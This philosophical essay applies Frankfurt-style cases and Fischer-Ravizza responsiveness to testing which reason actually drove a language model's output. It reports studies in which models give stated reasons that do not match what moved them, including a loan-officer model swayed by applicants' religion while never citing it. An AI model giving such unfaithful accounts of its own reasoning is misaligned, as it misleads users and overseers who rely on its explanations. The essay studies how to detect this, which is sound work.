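# Frankfurt cases, finks and backup mechanisms: which reason moved an AI system when another would have produced the same output

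## Operative reasons and the test that removes them

An operative reason is the consideration that actually produced a decision. It can differ from the considerations that would justify the decision, and from any reason the decision-maker gives afterwards. Philosophers have long studied this difference in people, and courts face it when an employer gives one ground for a dismissal and the employee alleges another. AI researchers now face it with language models, which will explain almost any decision on request, though the explanation may have little to do with how the decision came about.

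One way to look for the operative reason is to remove a candidate reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. This removal test misleads when there is a backup, meaning anything that would have produced the same output without the operative reason. The best-known backup in philosophy is the intervener in Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment, who is ready to force a choice but never has to. AI systems also contain backups, some designed and some unplanned.

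### Justifying, citing and producing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is her motivating reason, the one that guided her. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it whether or not it moved her. Philosophers call a consideration of this kind a normative reason. At a press conference she will presumably cite the reduction in obesity, which is a good reason for the tax but played no part in her introducing it.

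An operative reason is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a motivating reason, and it does not have to be true. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, which he believes in even though she has been faithful.

Suppose someone asks a shop's customer-service assistant, which is built on a language model, for another customer's home address. A note on that customer's account records that a former partner has threatened her. The assistant registers that disclosure would endanger her and answers, "I can't share that information." The danger justifies the refusal. If the assistant then explains that sharing the address could put someone at risk, the danger is also the reason it cites. Both could be true even if the danger did not produce the refusal.

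It is a separate question because someone can have a good reason to do something and do it for a different reason. Someone might hoover early in the morning knowing both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The prospect of annoying the neighbour may or may not have been part of why they did it. Donald Davidson built an influential argument on this possibility in 1963. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* quote his observation that someone may have a reason for doing a thing, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson concluded that the reason why someone acts must also be a cause of the action. If he was right, reflecting on how good a reason the danger is cannot show that it caused the action.

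AI researchers have their own terms for part of this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) and its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process behind the output). It also adopts their argument that nobody can assess faithfulness by reading the explanation. One has to change something and check what the model then does.

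### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with numerical weights on the connections between them. Developers set the weights by training the network on enormous amounts of text. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Given "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

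The prompt is the text the network starts from. For the shop's assistant, it would contain the shop's instructions, the account record with its note, and the request for the address. Chatbots usually sample each token, drawing it at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. An experimenter can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

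Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model without such steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model wrote about a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers before choosing the coffee bean. The network computes its answer from a sequence that includes the written steps, so they can influence the answer, but they don't have to. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the content and logical validity of these traces can be surprisingly uncorrelated with whether the final answer is correct. A consideration that appears in the written reasoning therefore counts only as a cited reason until other evidence shows that it was operative.

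The address example also requires distinguishing the model, which is the network, from the system, which is the product a company builds around it. The system may include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

For a machine of this sort, a reason means an internal state that carries information about something, such as the danger to the customer, and that the network uses to compute its answer. The definition leaves open whether the system believes, wants or feels anything.

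That openness is deliberate, because philosophers disagree sharply. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that language models have any control that responds to reasons, arguing that they select among alternatives by likelihood or by scoring procedures and never evaluate reasons as reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree. There may even be normative reasons for things without minds. Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when there is smoke. Whoever is right, one can still ask whether the information about the danger led to the refusal or was only present in the network while something else led to it.

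### Taking the reason away

The removal test is whether the output would have differed if the reason had been absent. Hume gave a version of this condition as a definition of cause in 1748, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", and Lewis's *Causation* (1973) used that sentence as the starting point for a full theory. Lawyers call it the but-for test. The US Supreme Court applied it to dismissals "because of" sex in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which concerned employers who allegedly fired employees for being homosexual or transgender. Under the test, judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", according to the opinion as quoted in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*.

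Judges can only imagine the changed case, since nobody can send an employer back to the morning of the dismissal with one fact altered. An experimenter can nearly do this with a language model by keeping the weights fixed and changing one sentence of the prompt, and each run takes very little compute. In the address example, the experimenter deletes the note about the threat and asks again. The test doesn't require access to the network's internals or a judgment about how sincere the explanation sounds.

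Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the removal test to loan decisions, among others. They made two versions of each application, identical except for the feature under test, and asked a model acting as loan officer to approve or reject each one. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rejected one version and approved the other. In its written reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when it rejected the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it, and it never cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Here the removal test works as intended, because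 it detects an influence that the stated reasons omit.

A single flipped pair would be weak evidence, because sampling alone can flip a decision. Chance should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted the flips in each direction and tested whether one direction was significantly more common.

An edit can also change the output regardless of what it removes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested for this. Models chose among candidates with short profiles and named something that a rejected profile lacked. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then removed that reason by inserting a sentence with a date of death, and the model switched to that film. Inserting an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football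 season at the same place did not change the choice. Rastogi used greedy decoding to rule out random variation, and unedited re-runs reproduced the original choice in all 1,264 cases.

For that film, the stated reason had some effect on the choice, but the overall results are more mixed. For three small models choosing among four options, the missing fact moved the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, with an interval from 1.54 to 8.26), but three other models showed no significant effect. The clearest result was that the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more in the profile the model had criticised than in one it had never mentioned. A changed output is therefore evidence for a reason only when it is compared with the effect of a control edit of this kind.

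The experimenter must also decide what, if anything, will replace the reason. Deleting the note leaves the assistant with no information about danger. Replacing it with a note that the customer publishes her address on her own website gives the assistant a new reason to disclose the address. The two edits might well produce different answers.

### Three backups for one refusal

These problems all arise when the output changes, and careful design does much to solve them. Backups cause a problem when the output stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of causation in terms of counterfactual conditionals. Cases with a backup cause are among the standard counterexamples.

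Suppose the assistant refused because it registered the threat in the note. It also knows a privacy rule, under which staff never give a customer's address to a third party, but the rule played no part in this refusal. Without the note, the assistant would have applied the rule and declined in the same words.

The backup might instead sit inside the network. A component in a later layer might normally contribute little to the refusal but cause it if the danger signal were missing. If an experimenter blanked out that signal, the assistant would still refuse.

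Or the shop may run a filter that replaces any message from the model containing an address with the sentence "I can't share that information." Without the note, the model would have typed out the address, but the person asking would still have read the refusal.

In a contrasting case, the danger had no effect on the assistant. It declined because of the privacy rule, would have declined for any customer, and mentioned the danger only when asked why it had declined.

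| Case | What produced the refusal | What happens without the danger | Result of the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | The danger | The assistant gives the address | Change |
| Privacy rule in reserve | The danger | The model applies the rule | No change |
| Later component in reserve | The danger | The component carries the refusal | No change |
| Filter in reserve | The danger | The filter replaces the address | No change |
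| Danger only cited | The privacy rule | The rule works as before | No change |

If the system still refuses when the danger is removed, this excludes only the top row, where the danger produced the refusal and there was no backup reason. Someone who concludes that the danger was a pretext will be right about the bottom row but wrong about the three rows above it.

The two cases with the privacy rule are hard to tell apart because they contain the same note and the same rule, and both assistants refuse with or without the note. They differ in what caused the refusal on the actual run: one assistant acted on the danger, and the other merely cited it. Causal modellers can express this difference in equations, but it doesn't show up in the pair of outputs. It matters to the customer because, in a shop without the rule, the assistant that acted on the danger would still protect her, while the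 other would hand over her address.

Researchers who use removal tests often respect this limit. Arcuschin and colleagues treat pairs with matching decisions as a lack of evidence for influence, not as evidence against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies a related test, which inserts random adjectives into the input and checks whether the model's explanation mentions them when its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the test does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

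*RFEval* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. It gives a model altered reasoning and counts the reasoning as a causal influence only if the model then changes its position, either in its later reasoning or in its answer. Including the later reasoning helps somewhat, since a model that falls back on the privacy rule may write about the rule. But reasoning that produced the original answer would still fail the test if a backup restored both the argument and the answer.

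The difficulty also affects the definition of a reason. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Researchers test whether the information is present by training a simple classifier to read it from the network's activity. They test whether it is used by erasing or altering it and observing the system's behaviour. In one such study, erasing information about grammatical number impaired a model's subject-verb agreement. This second test is a removal test, so a state that the network was using will appear unused if a later component compensates for the loss.

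## Frankfurt cases: an intervener that never acts

The privacy rule that the shop's assistant never had to apply closely resembles a case from the philosophy of free will. Philosophers who agreed on little else about freedom long accepted the principle of alternate possibilities (PAP): a person is morally responsible for an action only if that person could have done otherwise. Like the removal test, PAP bases a conclusion about what happened on what could have happened instead. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that PAP is false, using a counterexample in which a backup is present but never acts.

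### From a threat to Black

Frankfurt noticed that in the usual illustrations of PAP, the same circumstance both brings an action about and makes it unavoidable, as when a hypnotist makes someone act. But a circumstance could make an action unavoidable without bringing it about. He approached such cases through threats. A man called Jones has already decided, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it.

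Frankfurt describes several men who fit this outline. A stubborn Jones ignores the threat and would have ignored it even if he had decided on something else, so the threat takes no alternative away from him. A panicked Jones forgets his earlier decision and acts out of fear alone. A steady Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts on the decision he had already made.

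The removal test cannot distinguish the panicked Jones from the steady one. Both would presumably still act without the threat, because both had already decided to, and both would still act without the earlier decision, because the threat would have moved either of them. Yet only the panicked Jones acted out of fear, and Frankfurt holds only the steady one responsible. He admits that in practice it would be very difficult to know which Jones one was dealing with, or whether Jones had acted from both motives.

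A defender of PAP can answer that the steady Jones could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with an intervener, Black, whom Jones could not defy. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and does nothing unless it is clear to him that Jones is going to decide on something else. In that case, he would make sure that Jones decided to perform the action and performed it. Black might use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of the brain. Frankfurt lets anyone with a theory of what "could have done otherwise" means choose whatever method would rule it out. In a footnote, he suggests that Black might know when to step in because Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other.

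Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done anything else, but it would be odd to excuse him for that, since he deliberated and acted just as he would have if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, and that PAP is therefore false. Frankfurt allows that a programmed machine, or natural forces with no design behind them, could take Black's place. Philosophers use the term "counterfactual intervener" for a backup like Black, which watches the agent and acts only if the agent is about to do something else.

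### Explanation before blame

Frankfurt's objection to PAP concerns explanation. Black's readiness to intervene guarantees the action but does not help explain why Jones performed it. Frankfurt writes that one could subtract Black from the story "without affecting what happened or why it happened in any way". The phrase "or why it happened" is essential, because subtracting the threat from the panicked Jones's story would probably leave the action in place too, but Jones would then have acted for a different reason.

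Frankfurt then argues that if a fact does not help explain what someone did, there is no reason to give it weight in judging whether they are responsible. People do accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, but he thinks this is because they assume it was why the person acted. He ends by proposing a replacement for PAP, under which a person is not responsible for an action if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. Because of the word "only", the new principle does not excuse someone who acted partly because they had no alternative but also because they really wanted to.

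A philosopher who thinks that responsibility requires open alternatives can accept the explanatory claim, agreeing that Jones acted entirely on his own reasons, but reject the moral claim and deny that he is to blame. The explanatory claim is the one that matters for operative reasons, and it also holds outside ethics. When the mains supply is working, a hospital's emergency generator does not explain why the lights are on, even though it would have kept them on if the mains had failed.

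Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, reads Frankfurt's argument as a recipe for making counterexamples, and the Black case is only one of them. The recipe starts with a case in which something both compels an action and rules out alternatives, such as Ann's kleptomania making her steal a bag. It then changes the case so that her own reasons produce the action before the compulsion can. Ann now willingly decides to steal the bag, but if she had decided not to, her latent kleptomania would have made her steal it anyway. In both versions she has kleptomania and cannot avoid the theft, but the cause of the theft differs, and Kaiserman judges her responsible only in the second. The backup in this case is part of the agent, as the privacy rule is part of the assistant.

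### When the intervener would step in

An intervener like Black could act at either of two points, and Vihvelin argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that much of the literature has confused them. A late intervener acts once the agent begins to choose or do the wrong thing. In John Locke's example, a man happily stays in a room, unaware that the door is locked. The door is a late intervener because it would stop him only if he tried to leave. An early intervener, like Frankfurt's Black, acts on a prior sign, such as a twitch or a blush, before the agent has begun to choose. Vihvelin calls late interveners "conditional" and early ones "counterfactual", but most writers use "counterfactual intervener" for both.

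Vihvelin argues that a late intervener cannot refute the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), because the agent remains free to begin choosing otherwise. Everyone should accept that John Wilkes Booth would be responsible for killing Lincoln even if someone had stood ready to force him to do it. But this shows only that people can be responsible for an action they could not avoid when it followed from a choice they could have avoided.

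Vihvelin thinks that an early intervener fails as well, and argues this with a bet on a fair coin. The person betting on heads has a friend, also called Black, who can somehow predict each evening's toss in the morning. If Black foresees tails, he rigs the coin to land heads. One morning he foresees heads, does nothing and retires for the day. That evening the coin lands heads, though it had a 50% chance of landing tails, so the loser has no grounds for complaint about that toss. The coin will never land tails while Black is around, but Vihvelin says it still can on the tosses he leaves alone. By the same reasoning, Jones would still be able to choose otherwise when Black leaves him alone.

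In *Free Will IX*, his lecture notes for an MIT course, Holton objects that what can happen depends on what one holds fixed. If Black and his intentions are held fixed, the coin lands tails in no possible world. Holton still thinks Vihvelin is partly right. When Black does not interfere, the coin falls as it does because of its own fairness, and Jones likewise exercises his own capacity to choose. On this view, responsibility comes from exercising that capacity, whether or not there was an alternative. Other philosophers hold that Jones also keeps the ability to do otherwise, and that Black is a fink, ready to remove that ability at the moment Jones would use it. Neil Levy has argued that an intervener's mere presence may change what an agent is able to do, though *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* maintains that Frankfurt's direct argument against PAP survives this.

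### The flicker that remains

Black cannot remove every alternative, however early he acts. Peter van Inwagen and Margery Naylor pointed out that the events leading to the action would differ if Black stepped in, so something is still up to Jones, even if only whether he acts with or without Black's help.

John Martin Fischer calls such leftovers flickers of freedom and replies that they are too slight to matter. *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (Fischer 2012) illustrates this with a voter, Jones. Black, a loyal Democrat, has put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones raises his left eyebrow, he is going to choose Obama, and the chip does nothing. If he raises his right eyebrow, he is going to choose Romney, and the chip will make him choose Obama instead. Jones raises his left eyebrow and votes for Obama on his own. He could have differed only by involuntarily raising the other eyebrow, and it is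 hard to see how that possibility could make him responsible for his vote.

Fischer's reply is persuasive about responsibility, but the flicker is still useful for finding the operative reason. The eyebrow's movement has no moral weight, but it is good evidence of which process was about to produce the vote. A researcher who removes a reason from a model's prompt and gets the same output can look for a similar difference earlier in the computation.

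### How reliable is the sign?

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised a dilemma about the prior sign. If the sign does not settle what Jones will choose, he could raise his left eyebrow and still begin to choose Romney at the last moment, so he has an alternative. If the sign does settle it, an earlier state of affairs determined his choice. Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody is responsible for a choice that earlier events determined, will then deny that Jones is responsible, and insisting that he is would beg the question against them.

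*Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases* (Loutensock 2021), a prize-winning student essay, sets out Ginet's version. Ginet considers three conditions on a sign that settles Jones's choice: Jones could have prevented the sign, he knew how to, and he knew that the action would be unavoidable once it occurred. If all three are true, Jones is responsible for letting the sign occur, which he could have avoided, and PAP stands. If any is false, Ginet says, Jones could not have avoided the action even without Black, and calling him responsible assumes what Frankfurt set out to prove.

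Loutensock answers that ignorance of the consequences need not matter. Suppose a man with a drinking problem goes to a bar that he could easily have avoided, not knowing that once inside he is bound to drink. He is still to blame for drinking. That seems right, and it counts against Ginet's third condition. Loutensock also proposes that Black start watching earlier, so that he would have forced the sign as well if necessary. This helps less, because Ginet can ask how Black would know when to force the sign, and Loutensock accepts that Black may then have to be present throughout Jones's life.

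Fischer responds by accepting determinism and claiming only, at first, that if the voter is not responsible, the lack of alternatives is not what excuses him. He treats whether determinism undermines responsibility in some other way as a further question, which he answers by examining the control exercised in the process that actually produced the vote. *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* argues that the dilemma still succeeds. Fischer acknowledges that nobody on his side has described a case in which the agent has no alternatives at all and still plausibly seems responsible, and he bases his view on other considerations as well as the examples.

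None of this affects the explanatory claim. Even if an earlier state of Jones's brain settled his choice, his own reasons may have been what settled it, and Black still did nothing.

### Would a forced Jones be acting?

Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, raises a different objection. Frankfurt's argument requires that Jones would have performed the same action under Black's control, and Alvarez argues that Black could do nothing to ensure this. If an earthquake shakes Jim's limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba, Jim has not danced. If one man presses another's finger against a trigger, the man who pressed did the shooting. She argues that the same is true of decisions. Black might produce in Jones's brain an exact copy of the events that occur when Jones decides, but the result would not be Jones's decision, because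 it would not come from his weighing anything up. Threats and bribes do get people to act, but leave them able to refuse. She concludes that Jones could have avoided the action, because he would not have acted if Black had taken control.

In a variant by Fischer, Black would destroy Jones's brain at the first sign of the wrong decision, rather than force him to act. Jones can therefore either do what Black wants or do nothing. Alvarez replies that doing nothing is a way of doing otherwise, and that it was up to Jones whether he acted.

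Kaiserman's altered case of Ann suggests another answer, although Kaiserman does not use it for this purpose. Ann's backup would work through her own desires, and stealing a bag out of kleptomania looks much more like an action than having one's finger pressed does. Alvarez would probably deny that such a theft is unavoidable, since she says that people who compulsively wash or count can refrain on any particular occasion, and that the compulsion lies in the pattern. Alvarez's objection seems to need this strong claim about compulsion once the backup is inside the agent.

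Her distinction applies to the shop's filter. When the filter steps in, the person asking reads a refusal that the model never made. An experimenter whose removal test compares only the words on the screen cannot tell this refusal from one the model wrote, but can do so by also recording the model's output before filtering.

### A second process in the same head

Mele and Robb's *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) tried to escape the dilemma by doing without the sign. Bob is considering whether to steal a car. Without Bob's knowledge, Black has started a process in Bob's brain that will deterministically produce the decision to steal at a particular moment, unless Bob reaches that decision by himself. Bob's own deliberation runs alongside this process, and its outcome is not determined. At the crucial moment, his deliberation leads him to decide to steal, which preempts Black's process.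 As Ginet and Palmer (2010) summarise the case in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, Black's process would otherwise have caused the decision at the precise time Bob made it. Black doesn't need to watch or predict anything. To rule out a contrary decision, Mele and Robb add that if the two processes had diverged, Black's would have disabled the parts of the brain Bob needed to decide against the theft.

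Widerker and Carlos Moya ask what stops Black's process from causing Bob's decision. The process must still be active at the moment of decision, or it could not guarantee the outcome. But if it is active and deterministic, it is hard to see why it does not cause the decision as well. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's constitution gives his own deliberation priority when the two processes coincide, but this leaves unexplained how his deliberation stops Black's process.

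Derk Pereboom questions whether Bob's deliberation is still undetermined when every other route is closed. He compares it to an atom that might swerve at random but is falling through a tube that fits it exactly. Moya argues further that a brain with its other routes disabled can no longer respond to reasons, so Bob would decide to steal the car even after learning that a device in it kills almost anyone who tries.

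Widerker and Moya question whether Black's backup process was idle. The objections about flickers, signs and forced movements instead all grant that Jones acted on his own reasons, and dispute whether he had an alternative or was responsible. If Black's process also caused Bob's decision, the decision was overdetermined, and Bob's reasons are only part of the explanation. Anyone who claims that one process preempted another must therefore explain what stopped the other.

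Pereboom presents his own example as one where the agent is responsible, has no robust alternative and is clearly not causally determined to decide as he does. Joe is considering claiming a tax deduction he knows is illegal. He strongly wants to advance his own interests, and only a moral reason could lead him not to claim it. For that to happen, he would first have to reach a certain level of attention to moral reasons. He could reach it voluntarily, and even then he might still decide to claim the deduction. Someone has secretly implanted a device that would detect that level of attention and make him claim it. Joe never becomes that attentive, so the device stays idle and he decides to cheat on his own.

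The device responds to a step that Joe would have to take before deciding otherwise. That step would not settle his decision, so Pereboom avoids relying on a sign that does. Joe could have paid more attention to the moral reasons, but Pereboom argues that this alternative is not robust. *On Robust Alternate Possibilities and the Tax Evasion Case* explains that, on his view, an agent has a robust alternative if she could have acted in a way that she knew would have freed her of responsibility. Joe does not know that paying more attention to the moral reasons would set off the device and so free him of responsibility.

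The same article disputes this account of robustness, and Moya has a further objection. According to *On Contextual Alternatives* (Patarroyo 2023), Moya argues that an alternative that looks insignificant can become important enough to excuse someone in extreme circumstances. Joe's circumstances are extreme, and with the device in place, attending to moral reasons may have been the best he could do. Patarroyo doubts that the objection succeeds.

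### How other people judge these cases

Frankfurt relies on the judgement that Jones is responsible, and experimenters have tested whether people outside philosophy share it. The largest of these studies, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019), surveyed people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. It gave 2,887 participants a story about Martin, who is deciding whether to kill a friend who is having an affair with Martin's wife. Scientists have secretly had a chip implanted in Martin's brain. They will let him decide for himself, but if he decides against the killing, they will use the chip to change his mind. Martin decides to kill his friend and does so, and the scientists never interfere.

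The researchers excluded 362 people who wrongly answered that the scientists had to interfere. Of the remaining 2,525, 82% said Martin acted freely. On scales from 1 to 7, they gave average ratings of 5.90 for blame and 5.00 for his control over the killing. Respondents in Asia gave lower ratings than those elsewhere for freedom, control, blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that people in East Asia more often explain behaviour by the situation than by the person's character.

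These results support Frankfurt less than they might seem to. Martin's scientists are late interveners, who would act only after he had decided against the killing, so he could still decide differently. Vihvelin could accept every rating. The survey also had no version of the story without the scientists. Its only other story described a murder in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and 47% of respondents said that murderer acted freely. The survey can therefore show that people blame Martin a great deal, but not that they blame him as much as they would if he had never had the chip.

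Jason Miller and Feltz (2011), in *Frankfurt and the folk*, found a similar result in two smaller studies, where participants blamed agents who lacked the relevant alternatives. Feltz and other colleagues later raised the worry that people who give compatibilist answers may ascribe free will to a character whatever the story says, even when fate makes the action inevitable. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, call this the "Free Will No Matter What" hypothesis. If it is true, high ratings for Martin are weak evidence of how people understand interveners.

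The comprehension question is more informative about operative reasons. About seven in eight readers correctly answered that the scientists did not have to interfere. Most people can therefore distinguish an idle backup from the actual cause when a narrator has told them which was which, but an experimenter testing a language model has no narrator to tell them which reason produced the output.

### Which structure fits a network run

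Suppose that the shop's assistant uses greedy decoding and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The network's state partway through its computation then determines the answer. This is the deterministic side of the dilemma, but it isn't a problem here, because a reason can be operative in a deterministic process and nobody needs to show that the assistant is free. A reliable sign of what the assistant is about to do is also easier to find than in the philosophers' cases, which use invented signs such as twitches and eyebrow movements. An engineer could train a classifier to detect from an early layer that the model was about to give out the address, and have it force a refusal, which would reproduce Fischer's voter case in software.

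The backups already in the shop's system correspond to other cases. The filter is a late intervener, since it acts on text the model has already written. The privacy rule resembles the threat to the steady Jones because the assistant is aware of the rule and would have followed it, but acts for a different reason.

The later network component is closest to Black's process in Bob's brain. It does not have to watch or predict the model's choice, because both routes to the refusal run through the same network. Unlike in Bob's case, both routes are determined, so the doubt about whether Bob's deliberation was really open does not arise. Widerker and Moya's question still applies, because a component that is active during the actual run may have contributed to the refusal instead of merely being in reserve. Mele and Robb could only stipulate that one process takes priority, but a researcher can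 measure what the later component contributes with the danger signal present and with it removed.

Sampling adds chance when the program draws a token. By then the danger has already affected the token probabilities, whereas in Bob's case chance is part of the deliberation. Even if an early layer indicates a 95% chance of refusal, the program can still draw a token that leads to compliance. To guarantee a refusal, an intervener would have to wait for the drawn token or raise the probability of refusal to 100%. The sign becomes more reliable as the answer goes on, because a reply that has begun with "I can't" will very probably end as a refusal.

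For the removal test, this means that a reason may change how often the assistant refuses without changing what it does on a given run. A backup may then only partly replace a reason that has been removed. Suppose the assistant refuses in 99% of runs with the note about the threat and in 97% without it. A single pair of runs would almost certainly show two refusals, and the experimenter would need several hundred runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. Even then, the two percentage points would measure only the part of the danger's effect that the backup failed to replace, and the danger might have caused nearly all the refusals in the original runs.

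## Fischer and Ravizza on the process that actually produced the action

If Frankfurt was right, Jones is responsible for a choice he could not have avoided, so his responsibility must have some basis other than open alternatives. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look for that basis in the actual sequence, the chain of events that led to the action, and leave out what would have happened otherwise. They still use counterfactuals, asking how the process that produced the action would have behaved if the reasons had been different, but they ignore any backup that would have replaced that process. This amounts to a removal test that holds more things fixed, and it could in principle detect an operative reason that the ordinary test misses.

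### A car that can only turn right

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses two cars to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. The first car works normally, and its driver turns right but could have turned left. The second car's steering is broken, so that it would go right along the same path even if its driver tried to steer another way. Its driver doesn't know this and steers right, so the fault doesn't affect the turn. Fischer says that both drivers have guidance control, because they guide the car to the right in the normal way. Only the first has regulative control, the power to guide it somewhere else. He argues that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

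The backup can also be part of the agent, like Ann's kleptomania. In Fischer's example, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, quickly decides to help, and rescues her. If he had considered walking on, an irresistible feeling of guilt would have driven him into the water. He never considers it, so the guilt plays no part, and he deserves praise for the rescue.

Being ready to take over is not a form of control in this sense. *Agentially Controlled Action* makes the related point that people can usually override their breathing, but this ability does not make the breaths they leave to the body actions they control. Similarly, a driving instructor with a second set of pedals is not driving while the pupil drives.

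According to Fischer and Ravizza, an agent has guidance control of an action when it issues from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that people make mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them. They do this by coming to believe, through moral education, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. It is doubtful that any language model meets this condition. But ownership bears on whether an agent is responsible, and a reason can produce an output through a mechanism that nobody owns, so responsiveness is the part of the theory that helps with operative reasons.

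### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to choose and act in accordance with the reasons one has recognised. An account of responsibility has to say how much of each it requires.

Strong responsiveness requires that, if there were a sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism operated, the agent would recognise that reason and do otherwise. Someone who knows they should stop watching television and go to bed but keeps watching fails this condition. Weakness of will is not normally an excuse, so the condition is too demanding. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation, with the same laws of nature, in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. In *Moral Responsibility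 for Actions* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza argue that this condition is not demanding enough.

An example from Michael McKenna shows why. Edwina does not help Edward, and the only thing she would have treated as a reason to help him is his wearing a Yankees cap. She is weakly responsive, but her grasp of reasons is bizarre. It would be no saner if she also treated his smelling of garlic or having just sung a Beatles song as reasons to help him.

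Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. Regular receptivity requires the agent to recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise across a range of situations in which the mechanism operates. These reasons must form an understandable pattern, and some must be moral. For example, someone who thinks £500 is too much to pay for a flight should think the same of £600. As a check, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer questioning the agent about such cases. Weak reactivity requires the agent to do otherwise for the recognised reason in at least one of these situations.

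Fischer and Ravizza require only a single reaction because they think it shows that the same kind of mechanism can react to the actual reason too. McKenna and Alfred Mele find this requirement too weak. Mele's counterexample is an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire but for hardly any other reason. That he would leave in a fire makes him weakly reactive, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding. McKenna suggests requiring stronger reactivity, though still weaker than receptivity, and reports Mele's remark that it would be hard to specify how much weaker.

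Coates and Swenson propose that responsibility comes in degrees. An agent is more responsible when the situations in which the mechanism would respond are more similar to the actual one. The agoraphobic responds only in a very different situation, so he would be at most slightly responsible. This version is also easier to apply to a language model. An experimenter can weaken the evidence of danger step by step, from an explicit threat to an ambiguous remark, and record the smallest change that affects how often the model refuses.

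### Holding the mechanism fixed

Applying the test to Jones starts with the mechanism that actually operated, his ordinary deliberation. One then imagines situations in which he has strong reasons against the action and deliberates in the same way. Situations in which Black's device takes over do not count, because a different mechanism then produces the action. In some of the remaining situations Jones does otherwise, so his deliberation was responsive to reasons, even though no reason could have changed his action while Black was watching. Fischer stresses that these other situations need not be open to Jones. They help to specify the dispositions of the mechanism that actually operated, much as saying what would happen if someone dropped a glass helps to describe its fragility.

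Suppose the shop's assistant refused to give out the address because of the note about the threat, with the privacy rule in reserve. If the experimenter deletes the note and keeps the rule inactive, as it was on the original run, the assistant gives out the address. Deleting the note alone would not have changed the refusal. Now suppose the assistant followed the rule and merely cited the danger. The rule was active on the original run, so the experimenter leaves it active, and deleting the note makes no difference. Fischer and Ravizza's procedure thus distinguishes two assistants that the ordinary removal test cannot.

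It does so only if the experimenter knows what the rule was doing on the original run. Fischer and Ravizza take the actual mechanism as given and ask how responsive it is, but an experimenter has to discover the mechanism from the network's internal activity and then find a way to hold the rule in its original state while the prompt changes.

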